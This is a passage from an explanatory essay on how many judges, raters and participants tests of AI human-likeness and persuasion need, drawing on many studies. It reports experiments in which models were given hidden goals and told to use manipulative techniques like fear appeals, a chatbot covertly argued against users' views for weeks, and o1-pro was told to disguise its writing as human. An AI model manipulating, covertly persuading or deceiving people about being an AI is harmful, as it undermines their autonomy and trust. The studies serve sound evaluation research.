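An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester decides beforehand which pass rates count as practically the same as 50%, for example 40% to 60%. The AI passes only if the data rule out rates outside that range. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval must fall inside the range, so a small experiment, which gives a wider interval, makes passing harder.

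The Finnish final verdicts would fail this test, because their 90% interval runs from about 38% to 65%. With only 36 verdicts, even an 18–18 split would have failed. But the judges also gave a verdict after each question they asked, 178 in all. Averaging these for each judge gives a 90% interval of about 41% to 56%, which fits inside the range. The per-question verdicts are therefore better evidence for a pass than the final ones, although a range chosen after the results are known is less convincing than one fixed in advance.

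If an AI's true pass rate is exactly 50%, a tester needs about 215 independent verdicts for an 80% chance of showing that the rate lies between 40% and 60%. For a range of 45% to 55%, she needs about 860. She needs about 620 if she only wants to show that the rate is above 45%. This one-sided test suits testers who think an AI should also pass if people choose it more often than the human. GPT-4.5 with its persona passes it easily, since the interval for its pass rate starts at 67%, but would fail a test of whether people choose it and the human equally often.

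Large experiments can reveal differences that small ones would miss. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) collected one verdict from each of 3,824 people. The judges read a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by an AI. When the AI was GPT-5, judges asked to pick the human answer scored 0.27 on d′, a measure of how well people tell two things apart, where guessing scores 0. That corresponds to being right about 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the version of the formula. An experiment with 36 verdicts would miss an effect of this size about nine times in ten.

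Other judges, who saw the same kind of material but had to pick the AI's answer, did considerably better (d′ = 0.77). The wording of the task therefore changed the result by more than the gap between models that many testers try to detect.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to separate GPT-5's answers from human ones using features such as punctuation and typing errors. It was right 92.5% of the time. The answers clearly differed, but people made poor use of the differences. Even a pass in a very large experiment would therefore show only that the judges in that experiment could not tell the AI from a person.

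### More conversations or more judges?

A tester collecting 400 verdicts from displaced judges could show 400 transcripts to one judge each, or 40 transcripts to ten judges each. The first plan gives a more precise pass rate. If verdicts on the same transcript correlate at 0.3, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the second plan, because ten verdicts on one conversation reveal little about how the AI does in others. The second plan does show which transcripts judges disagree on, which is impossible with one verdict per transcript.

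Studies of how to rate AI output appear to disagree on whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that collecting one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than collecting two ratings for each of half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible than collecting fewer.

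*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflict. The study simulated experiments by repeatedly drawing items and raters from real datasets, then making one of two imaginary AI models slightly worse by randomly changing some of its answers. For each way of dividing a budget, it checked whether a significance test would detect the worse model.

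Earlier simulations had treated every rating as independent. But a rater who finds one comment offensive may tend to find others offensive too, just as a suspicious interrogator says "machine" in game after game. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for this, testers needed more ratings. On a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, the number needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

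The best number of raters per item also rose, but only for some measures. For how closely a model reproduced the whole spread of raters' opinions, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity dataset. For comparisons between each model's most common answer and the raters' most common answer, the best number stayed at 40 for the conversations and one for the toxic comments.

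These numbers are rough because the researchers tried no values between 10 and 20 and none above 100. The best number for the conversations could be higher than 100. Testers can still conclude that the best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on the measure. If only the majority verdict matters, one rater per item may be enough, provided there are many items. If testers care how opinions are distributed, for example because a chatbot that convinces a tenth of its readers is dangerous, they may need dozens of raters per item.

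Testers can often use fewer judges if they only want to rank several systems than if they want exact scores. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic voices in ten Indian languages from more than 1,900 native speakers. To get nearly the same ranking (a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from the full data), they would have needed only about 100 judges with seven systems and about 200 with five.

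The 0.95 target probably explains the surprising result that ranking fewer systems takes more people. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a ranking of seven, which still meets the target, but to 0.90 in a ranking of five, which does not. So the 100 raters' ranking may contain a mistake.

The ranking also depended on the number of sentences. With 200 raters, Anand and colleagues needed about 1,000 different sentences to rank five or seven systems reliably, and about 500 to rank three. If 200 people all heard the same few sentences, they might rank the voices differently after hearing another set.

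Scores needed more data to stabilize than ranks did. With 100 raters and seven systems, the 95% intervals were about 21 points wide on average, while the systems in second and third place were 5 points apart. Even the full set of comparisons could not separate those two. The leading system was 72 points ahead of second place, so identifying the winner would have taken far fewer raters.

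## How many people does a test of persuasion need?

A persuasion test may need fewer than a hundred people or more than ten thousand, depending mainly on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers.

One person is never enough to test persuasion, because nobody can observe what that person would have said without the conversation. If a woman's support for a congestion charge rises from 40 to 52 after she talks to a chatbot, it might have risen to 47 anyway, because the first question made her think about traffic. It might even have risen to 55, in which case the chatbot made her less supportive than she would have been.

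Researchers can estimate a chatbot's average effect by randomly assigning some people to talk to it and others not to. The answers of those who don't talk to it show roughly what the others would have said without it. Random differences between the two groups shrink as the groups get larger.

### The standard experiment

Each participant first rates how much she agrees with a statement, from 0 to 100. She then has a conversation, chosen at random, either with a persuader or on a neutral topic, and rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final scores. If both groups start at 45, and the persuaded group ends at 56 and the neutral group at 47, the effect is 9 points. The persuaded group rose 11 points, but 2 of those would have happened without the persuader.

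The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because most of the variation in final scores comes from opinions that people already held. If final scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points and correlate at 0.75 with the first scores, the spread that remains after allowing for the first scores is:

30 × √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 20 points

The number of people required is proportional to the square of this spread, so asking one question beforehand reduces it by more than half.

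The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group read cards that favoured one side, so the results show how persuasive the AI was relative to the cards. In a test about health supplements, one version of the AI was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, but it may still have been more persuasive than no argument at all.

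### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, persuadees discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

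AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. These were its leads over the human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

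The selected laypeople were among the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals that everyone argued for, received about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising with the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

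The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. With more than 1,000 conversations on each side, the experiment could rule out a lead of more than about two points for either.

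The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds. But speed, length and the number of claims fell together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control conversation, and 18 professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-pence gap between the AI's effect and the canvassers'. The control group had only 341 people, so the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap is held at 14.7 pence, the AI could have been from about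 twice to eleven times as effective.

### Why one persuader is not enough

If a single canvasser had held all the human conversations, the experiment would have measured her skill very precisely but revealed little about other canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore treated both persuaders and persuadees as samples from larger groups. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

final score = first score + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual persuadee + error

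The "individual persuader" term allows some people to be better at persuading than others of the same type. The "individual persuadee" term allows some people to give higher final scores than others, regardless of who is persuading them. Persuadees in the first three experiments averaged about four conversations each. Without the persuadee term, the model would treat one person's four answers as if they came from four people.

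A simple formula shows why the number of persuaders matters. Suppose that persuaders' true effects have a standard deviation of τ, that persuadees' scores have a remaining spread of s, and that J persuaders share N conversations equally. The standard error of their average effect, ignoring repeat conversations and uncertainty about the control group, is:

√(τ²/J + s²/N)

More conversations reduce only the second part. The canvassers held 975 conversations about policy. With τ at 3 points and s at 20, the 95% margin would be about 6 points either side if one canvasser held all 975, and 1.8 points if 19 canvassers shared them.

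The human persuaders differed surprisingly little. Within each type, the estimated standard deviation averaged only 0.7 points, so nineteen canvassers were probably plenty. But finding this out required testing a good number of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that no individual human persuader was estimated to exceed the AI's average. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over eight conversations has a standard error of 7 points, and the researchers' method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average. They also calculated that a new persuader would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI, but this assumes that talent follows a bell curve. Exceptional persuaders could exist but be too rare to appear among 56 debaters.

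The issues used in a persuasion test are a sample, as the people are. The AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten proposals, so a test on one proposal could have found a lead three times as large as a test on another. The model estimates a separate adjustment for each issue and doesn't treat the ten as a random sample. The published intervals therefore apply only to these ten proposals and don't include the uncertainty about other political questions.

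A test also needs a variety of AI models for the same reason, since more conversations with one model don't show how persuasive another is. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used 19,145 people to compare seven models, and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes an earlier analysis of seven studies, which found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people. The results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

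### Working out the sample size

To compare two equal groups, a tester needs to choose the smallest difference she wants to detect, d, and estimate the spread that remains after allowing for first scores, s. The number of people per group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that if the true difference is d, four experiments in five will find a significant result. With a spread of 20 points, the formula gives:

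| Difference to detect | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | AI against a neutral conversation | about 40 |
| 8.2 points | AI against random laypeople | about 95 |
| 5.6 points | AI against selected laypeople | about 200 |
| 4.6 points | AI against elite debaters | about 300 |
| 1 point | A very small effect | about 6,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Showing that a chatbot is persuasive therefore takes far fewer people than showing that it is more persuasive than a good human or another chatbot.

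The 20-point spread is an assumption, but it fits the published results fairly well. With 1,030 debater conversations and several thousand AI conversations, it implies a margin of error of about 1.3 points on the AI's lead, close to the reported 1.5. The calculation for 4.6 points also matches a real study's plan. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, aimed for 300 people per group to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, or 4.6 points on a 20-point spread.

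Three hundred people per group are enough to detect a lead of 4.6 points but not to measure it well, because the 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 7.8. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as they could rather than calculating a required sample size in advance. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, and so got intervals half as wide.

Experiments that are too small also exaggerate the effects they find. With 30 people per group, a difference has to exceed about 10 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 4.6 points, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice as large as it should be. Someone who reads only the successful small experiments will conclude that AI is much more persuasive than it is.

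### How many people developers have used

In 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of whether its model Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They gave every copy of the model a hidden goal, but told only some copies to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. About a third of the participants talked to each version, and the rest read cards instead.

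Splitting ten thousand people across three subjects, three countries and three conditions leaves about 370 in each of 27 groups. The researchers then split people again by their first answer. Those who started on the opposite side from the AI could "flip", and everyone else could only become more convinced. If half of each group started out opposed, about 190 people per group could flip. Detecting a rise in flips from 20% to 30% takes about 290 such people per group, so the researchers needed to combine countries, as they did for their main results.

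Counting flips also discards information. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 has flipped, while someone who moves from 10 to 45 has not.

DeepMind's test also shows why counting manipulative remarks isn't enough. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it hadn't. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but they didn't differ significantly from each other in persuasiveness.

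Anthropic needed only 50 people for an experiment on influence, because the effect was very large. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Several decisions had two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which one the agent favoured. The agent argued honestly for that option, so the experiment tested influence rather than manipulation.

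On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They therefore chose an option about 14% of the time when the agent opposed it and 86% of the time when the agent favoured it, a difference of 72 percentage points. The same 50 people were too few to establish whether the agent's position also affected the final recommendation, where the difference was 17 points and not statistically significant. Detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 130 people per group.

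Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran an academic experiment with 233 participants for *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Even with that many people split into only two groups, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 20, but probably not a difference of 3 or 4. The UK AI Security Institute has used more than 80,000 participants across dozens of studies in two years, according to its report *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

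### Can ratings replace measured change?

Asking people how persuasive a message is seems to require far fewer participants than measuring whether it changes their minds, because it needs no control group and a few dozen raters may be enough for a stable average. But the ratings are useful only if the messages that people rate as more persuasive actually persuade more.

The main evidence for ratings comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combined 40 results. After correcting for measurement error, it found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. It concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns.

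O'Keefe replied in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) that such correlations cannot show whether ratings put messages in the right order, because they compare people. A campaign choosing an advertisement needs to compare messages. Someone who already supports a congestion charge will probably find an advertisement for it convincing and also report a favourable attitude afterwards. This produces a positive correlation even if the advertisement changes nobody's mind.

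Suppose advertisement A has an average rating of 70 and moves opinions by 3 points, while B has an average rating of 60 and moves them by 6. A campaign that relied on ratings would choose A and get half the effect it would have got from B. This could happen even if, within each audience, the people who gave higher ratings also had more favourable attitudes. O'Keefe's objection seems logically right to me, though it doesn't establish how often relying on ratings leads to the wrong choice.

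Experiments on AI have produced mixed results on whether people's ratings of an AI predict how well it persuades them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Participants rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy. Yet it was not consistently better at changing beliefs when it argued for the conspiracy, and it produced more large changes when it argued against it. A tester looking for large changes in belief would have picked the wrong AI by relying on the ratings.

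Ratings fell along with persuasiveness when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, with persuadees rating its arguments about 12 points weaker. In the donation experiment, however, persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about their partner more highly. If so, the ratings were partly a result of persuasion and could not be used to identify which technique had caused it.

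Persuadees were also poor judges of honesty. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether persuadees thought the persuader had lied or made things up. A tester therefore can't use persuadees' impressions to find out whether a chatbot persuaded them honestly.

A measured change in attitude may not predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that the effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information, which work well for changing attitudes, were less effective at producing political action. A tester who cares about donations or petitions should measure those directly.

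### Effects that fade and effects that build up

Most experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation, when the effect is probably at its largest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues again surveyed the people whom the AI and human persuaders had tried to persuade. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

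Measuring lasting effects therefore takes a far larger experiment. With a 20-point spread, about 40 people per group are enough to detect an immediate effect of 12.9 points, but detecting a lasting effect of 1.9 points takes about 1,740. Only 69% of the persuadees in the policy experiments answered the later survey. At that rate, a tester would have to recruit about 2,500 people per group, and probably more, because first scores predict opinions less well after several months.

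The effects of repeated conversations might instead build up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

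Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The experiment was large enough to show that covert argument had a much smaller effect than open persuasion, but probably not to show that it had any effect. If the groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,600 people per group without an adjustment for earlier attitudes. Missing an effect that small matters little for that comparison, but a 1-point change could decide a close election.

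Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. That is a good reason not to apply a 21-point effect to everyone who uses a chatbot. Their findings are weaker evidence about how people respond to covert arguments they do encounter, because the two treatments differed in how often the policy came up and in how openly the AI argued.

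### What an average hides

Suppose the economic policy came up in conversations with only one person in ten. If the effect was 10 points on those people and zero on the rest, the average would be 1 point, the same as if everyone had moved by 1 point.

Researchers can look for a large effect on a few people by comparing how many in each group moved a long way. Imagine two chatbots that each move opinions by 2 points on average. One moves everybody by 2 points, and the other moves 4% of people by 50 points and the rest not at all. If scores also fluctuate at random with a 20-point spread, this is how many people we should expect to rise by more than 40 points:

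| Group | Share rising by more than 40 points | Expected number out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 2.3% | 7 |
| Chatbot that moves everyone by 2 points | 2.9% | 9 |
| Chatbot that moves 4% of people by 50 points | 5.0% | 15 |

With 300 people per group, chance could easily hide the difference between 9 and 15. A tester would need about 1,350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, some of the people who rose by more than 40 points would have done so anyway, so she could not tell which ones the second chatbot had moved. This is a serious limitation for a company worried about a single gatekeeper.

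Differences between known groups are easier to study. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low scores and 3.7 among those who started with fairly high ones, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

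Comparisons like these need more people than the main result does. Suppose a tester divides each group in half, for example into people under and over 45. To detect a difference between the effects on the two halves, she needs four times as many participants as she would to detect an overall effect of the same size. An experiment with 300 people per group can detect an average effect of 4.6 points, but it would need 1,200 per group to detect a 4.6-point difference between the effects on the two halves.

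## Which people should judge?

The right judges for a test depend on what its result is supposed to show. If a company wants to know how often customers will mistake its chatbot for a human employee, it should use ordinary customers as judges, because experts may notice things that customers would miss. For the same reason, it needs expert judges to support a claim that nobody can tell the chatbot from a person.

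| Judges | What their verdicts can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | How often the AI would fool the people who normally meet it |
| Experts | Whether a skilled person can find any difference between the AI and a human |
| People most at risk | How often the AI would fool those least able to recognise it |
| People who know the person imitated | Whether an imitation would fool friends or family |
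| AI models | Whether the text or recording contains a difference that software can find |

If experts can't tell an AI from a person, ordinary users probably can't either. But if ordinary users can't, experts still might.

### Readers who work with AI text every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to label 300 nonfiction articles as human or AI. The articles came in five batches of 60, and half of each batch was AI-written. Each human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and subtitle, so readers could not use the topic to tell them apart. Nobody told the readers which of their labels were wrong.

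Five people with varied backgrounds read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also just over half of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. They often took unusual words as a sign of AI, and they believed people write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true.

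The fifth reader edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. These five experts caught 93% of the AI articles in that batch on average and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. They also read the other four batches, and their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles across all five.

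The majority vote hid a serious failure by one expert, known as Annotator 3. These are the shares of AI articles that the experts detected:

| Source of the AI articles | Annotator 3 | Range of the other four | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90% to 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% to 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93.3% | 87% to 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 16.7% | 90% to 100% | 96.7% |
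| o1-pro, disguised | 0% | 87% to 100% | 100% |

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-pro during the experiments, so none of the experts was familiar with its writing. Annotator 3 relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, and detected only 5 of o1-pro's 30 articles. When the researchers also instructed o1-pro to disguise its writing as human, Annotator 3 detected none.

A tester who had hired only Annotator 3 would have concluded that o1-pro's articles were almost undetectable. She would have had no reason to doubt this from the expert's earlier results, which included detecting every article by Claude. The other four experts were hardly affected by the change to o1-pro, but averaging all five results makes it look as if everyone found its articles somewhat harder to detect, with 79% of the ordinary ones and 74% of the disguised ones detected. Testers should therefore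 publish each expert's results along with the majority verdict.

Annotator 2 caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. They had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of words that AI overuses. Inexperience with Claude can't fully explain these errors, because three other experts who had never used it caught at least 97% of its articles.

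The researchers looked for experts who resembled their best reader, so the experts were not a random sample of people who use AI to write. That reader's first score could have been partly luck. The four recruits are better evidence, because the researchers chose them for their background before measuring their skill. But all four could have succeeded even if only half of the people with this background were that good. A tester who recruits her own experts should check them on articles whose authorship she knows.

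These experts judged models from 2024, and writing by newer models could be harder to recognise. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed that software can still tell AI writing from human writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on recent stories, including some by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, than on older fiction. The study tested AI models as judges, so it doesn't show whether human experts can still tell the difference.

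### The right kind of expertise

Experts in a text's subject may not be good at recognising whether AI wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-made text, images or voices. Many of the judges were experts in the subject of the text. Twenty experienced oral surgeons correctly identified who had written a research manuscript 54% of the time, and 17 readers of medical school applications were right about personal statements 56% of the time. Surgeons can tell whether the surgery in a manuscript makes sense, but that doesn't help much if the AI has described it correctly.

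Ramos concludes that people generally do not beat chance reliably. His method overstates the evidence for this, because he calculated each confidence interval from the number of judges and ignored how many items each one judged. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy course identified 97% and 99% of AI-written statements. With a sample size of two, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so Ramos counts this result as no better than chance. Two raters are too few to represent their profession, but these two were clearly doing better than guessing.

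*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) reports that 19 annotators also did well, averaging 87.6% across nine languages. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. But people who rated their own expertise more highly tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. Self-rated expertise is therefore useful for choosing a panel, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, so testers shouldn't rely on it alone.

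Knowledge of AI may help judges more than being a native speaker of the language used. In the test by Segersven and Henttonen, colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. In 58 judgments that relied mainly on language, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 20. In 24 judgments that relied on what language models can and can't do, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by seven, though 24 is a small sample.

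Judges who know a community can help when the test is whether an AI can pass as a member of it. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Someone who had never climbed might not have noticed. A test of whether an AI could pass as a climber therefore needs climbers as judges, preferably including some who also know how chatbots write.

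### Students and online workers

Knowledge of AI did not reliably predict who would judge well in live chats. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither knowledge nor chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy across their two groups, undergraduates and online workers.

This is consistent with the results for articles. Russell's experts had hundreds of words to examine in each article, while the median chat had eight messages. Working with AI text every day is also a more specific qualification than high self-reported knowledge of language models. Each interrogator gave only four verdicts, too few to measure individual skill well, since someone who guesses every time has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four right. With scores this noisy, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

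The choice of group did matter. These are the pass rates for three of the AI witnesses:

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |

The online workers chose LLaMa with the persona over the real human significantly more than half the time, but the undergraduates did not. The gap between the groups was 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 32. Whether LLaMa seemed more human than humans would therefore depend on which group a tester recruited.

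LLaMa's overall pass rate of 56% is an average over 108 games with undergraduates and 139 with online workers, and it describes neither group. The rate would have been about 50% if three quarters of the games had been with undergraduates, and about 60% if three quarters had been with online workers. A tester who wants a figure for the public should weight each group's rate by its share of the public, which requires judges from every important group.

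The interrogators may not have caused the whole gap. The human witnesses came from the same group as the interrogators, so online workers compared LLaMa with other online workers, and undergraduates compared it with fellow students. Students could ask about their university, and may have been better at proving to one another that they were human. The AI's instructions also differed slightly between the groups. Researchers could isolate the effect of the judges by showing the same transcripts to displaced judges from both groups.

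Even a very large panel needs carefully chosen members. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges on three language tasks and three vision tasks. People labelled AI-written image captions as AI 46% of the time, and AI conversations 47% of the time. With so many judges, these averages are probably precise, but they don't show whether a minority could reliably distinguish AI from human work.

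Ordinary users also differ from test participants because nobody has warned them to look for a machine. Ramos summarises an experiment with 21 women who chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and those who had no warning were right 52% of the time. The experiment is tiny, but nearly every Turing test has the same problem because it warns its participants. A company that wants to know whether customers will recognise its chatbot should let some of them use it without a warning and then ask who they thought they were talking to.

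### People most at risk

An average over all users can hide a group that is very easy to fool. Suppose that children make up 5% of an app's users, and that its chatbot fools 90% of them but only 30% of adults. It then fools 33% of users overall, only slightly more than the figure for adults alone. A company responsible for the children's safety needs to test children, or at least not assume that adults' results apply to them.

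Some evidence suggests that accuracy varies with age and familiarity with AI. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 37 children aged 6 to 10 did no better than chance at recognising AI-made pictures, and significantly worse than adults. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, asked 397 people to listen to short conversations and decide whether one speaker was a machine. Younger listeners were more accurate than older ones. Those most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar. Gender and education made little difference.

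Li and colleagues think that as people become more familiar with AI, it may become harder for machines to pass as human. That is plausible if the machines stay the same, but a pass rate from a panel of AI enthusiasts may already underestimate how often machines fool people who rarely use AI. Testers can ask judges how much experience they have with AI and report the results for the least experienced separately.

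### Friends of the person imitated

Strangers can judge whether an AI seems human, but not whether it seems like the particular person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore recruited 20 friends of the man their system imitated, all of whom had known him for 2 to 13 years.

The friends noticed things that no stranger could have. One thought a phrase the man used at the end of conversations had come too early. Another had called the AI incompetent and expected the real man to push back. But when asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected any player of being an AI. The experiment was too small to establish whether friends could reliably tell the system from the man.

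The differences are larger when acquaintances and strangers judge the same imitation. In another test, the *Individual Turing Test*, Wellyanto and colleagues asked a man's acquaintances to rank possible replies by how likely he was to have written them. The AI imitating him had used his private messages. Current methods failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A pass rate from strangers would therefore underestimate how hard it is to fool people who know him.

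Friends make mistakes as judges even when no AI is involved. When three friends played the game and one imitated another, the third picked the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds. The 20 friends in the AI experiment were all men between 24 and 41, and most worked or studied in technology. A fraudster imitating the man might target his grandmother instead, so a test of that risk should include older relatives.

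For people who have published a lot online, an AI model may be able to replace a friend as judge. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 comments by active Reddit users, and it named the right user 69% of the time without web access. But Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers. These experiments used real people's writing, so researchers would still have to test whether models can detect an imitation.

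### Are some people gifted lie detectors?

A panel of experts would probably be little better than other people at detecting deception. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined decades of research on lie detection in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people are only slightly better than chance at telling strangers' lies from true statements. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), they found that judges' accuracy varied about as much as it would by luck alone if everyone had the same ability. People differed more in how readily they believed others.

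Other psychologists disagreed. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman tested thousands of people and reported that a few, whom they called wizards, were exceptionally good at detecting lies. Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that when so many people take a test, some could score high by chance.

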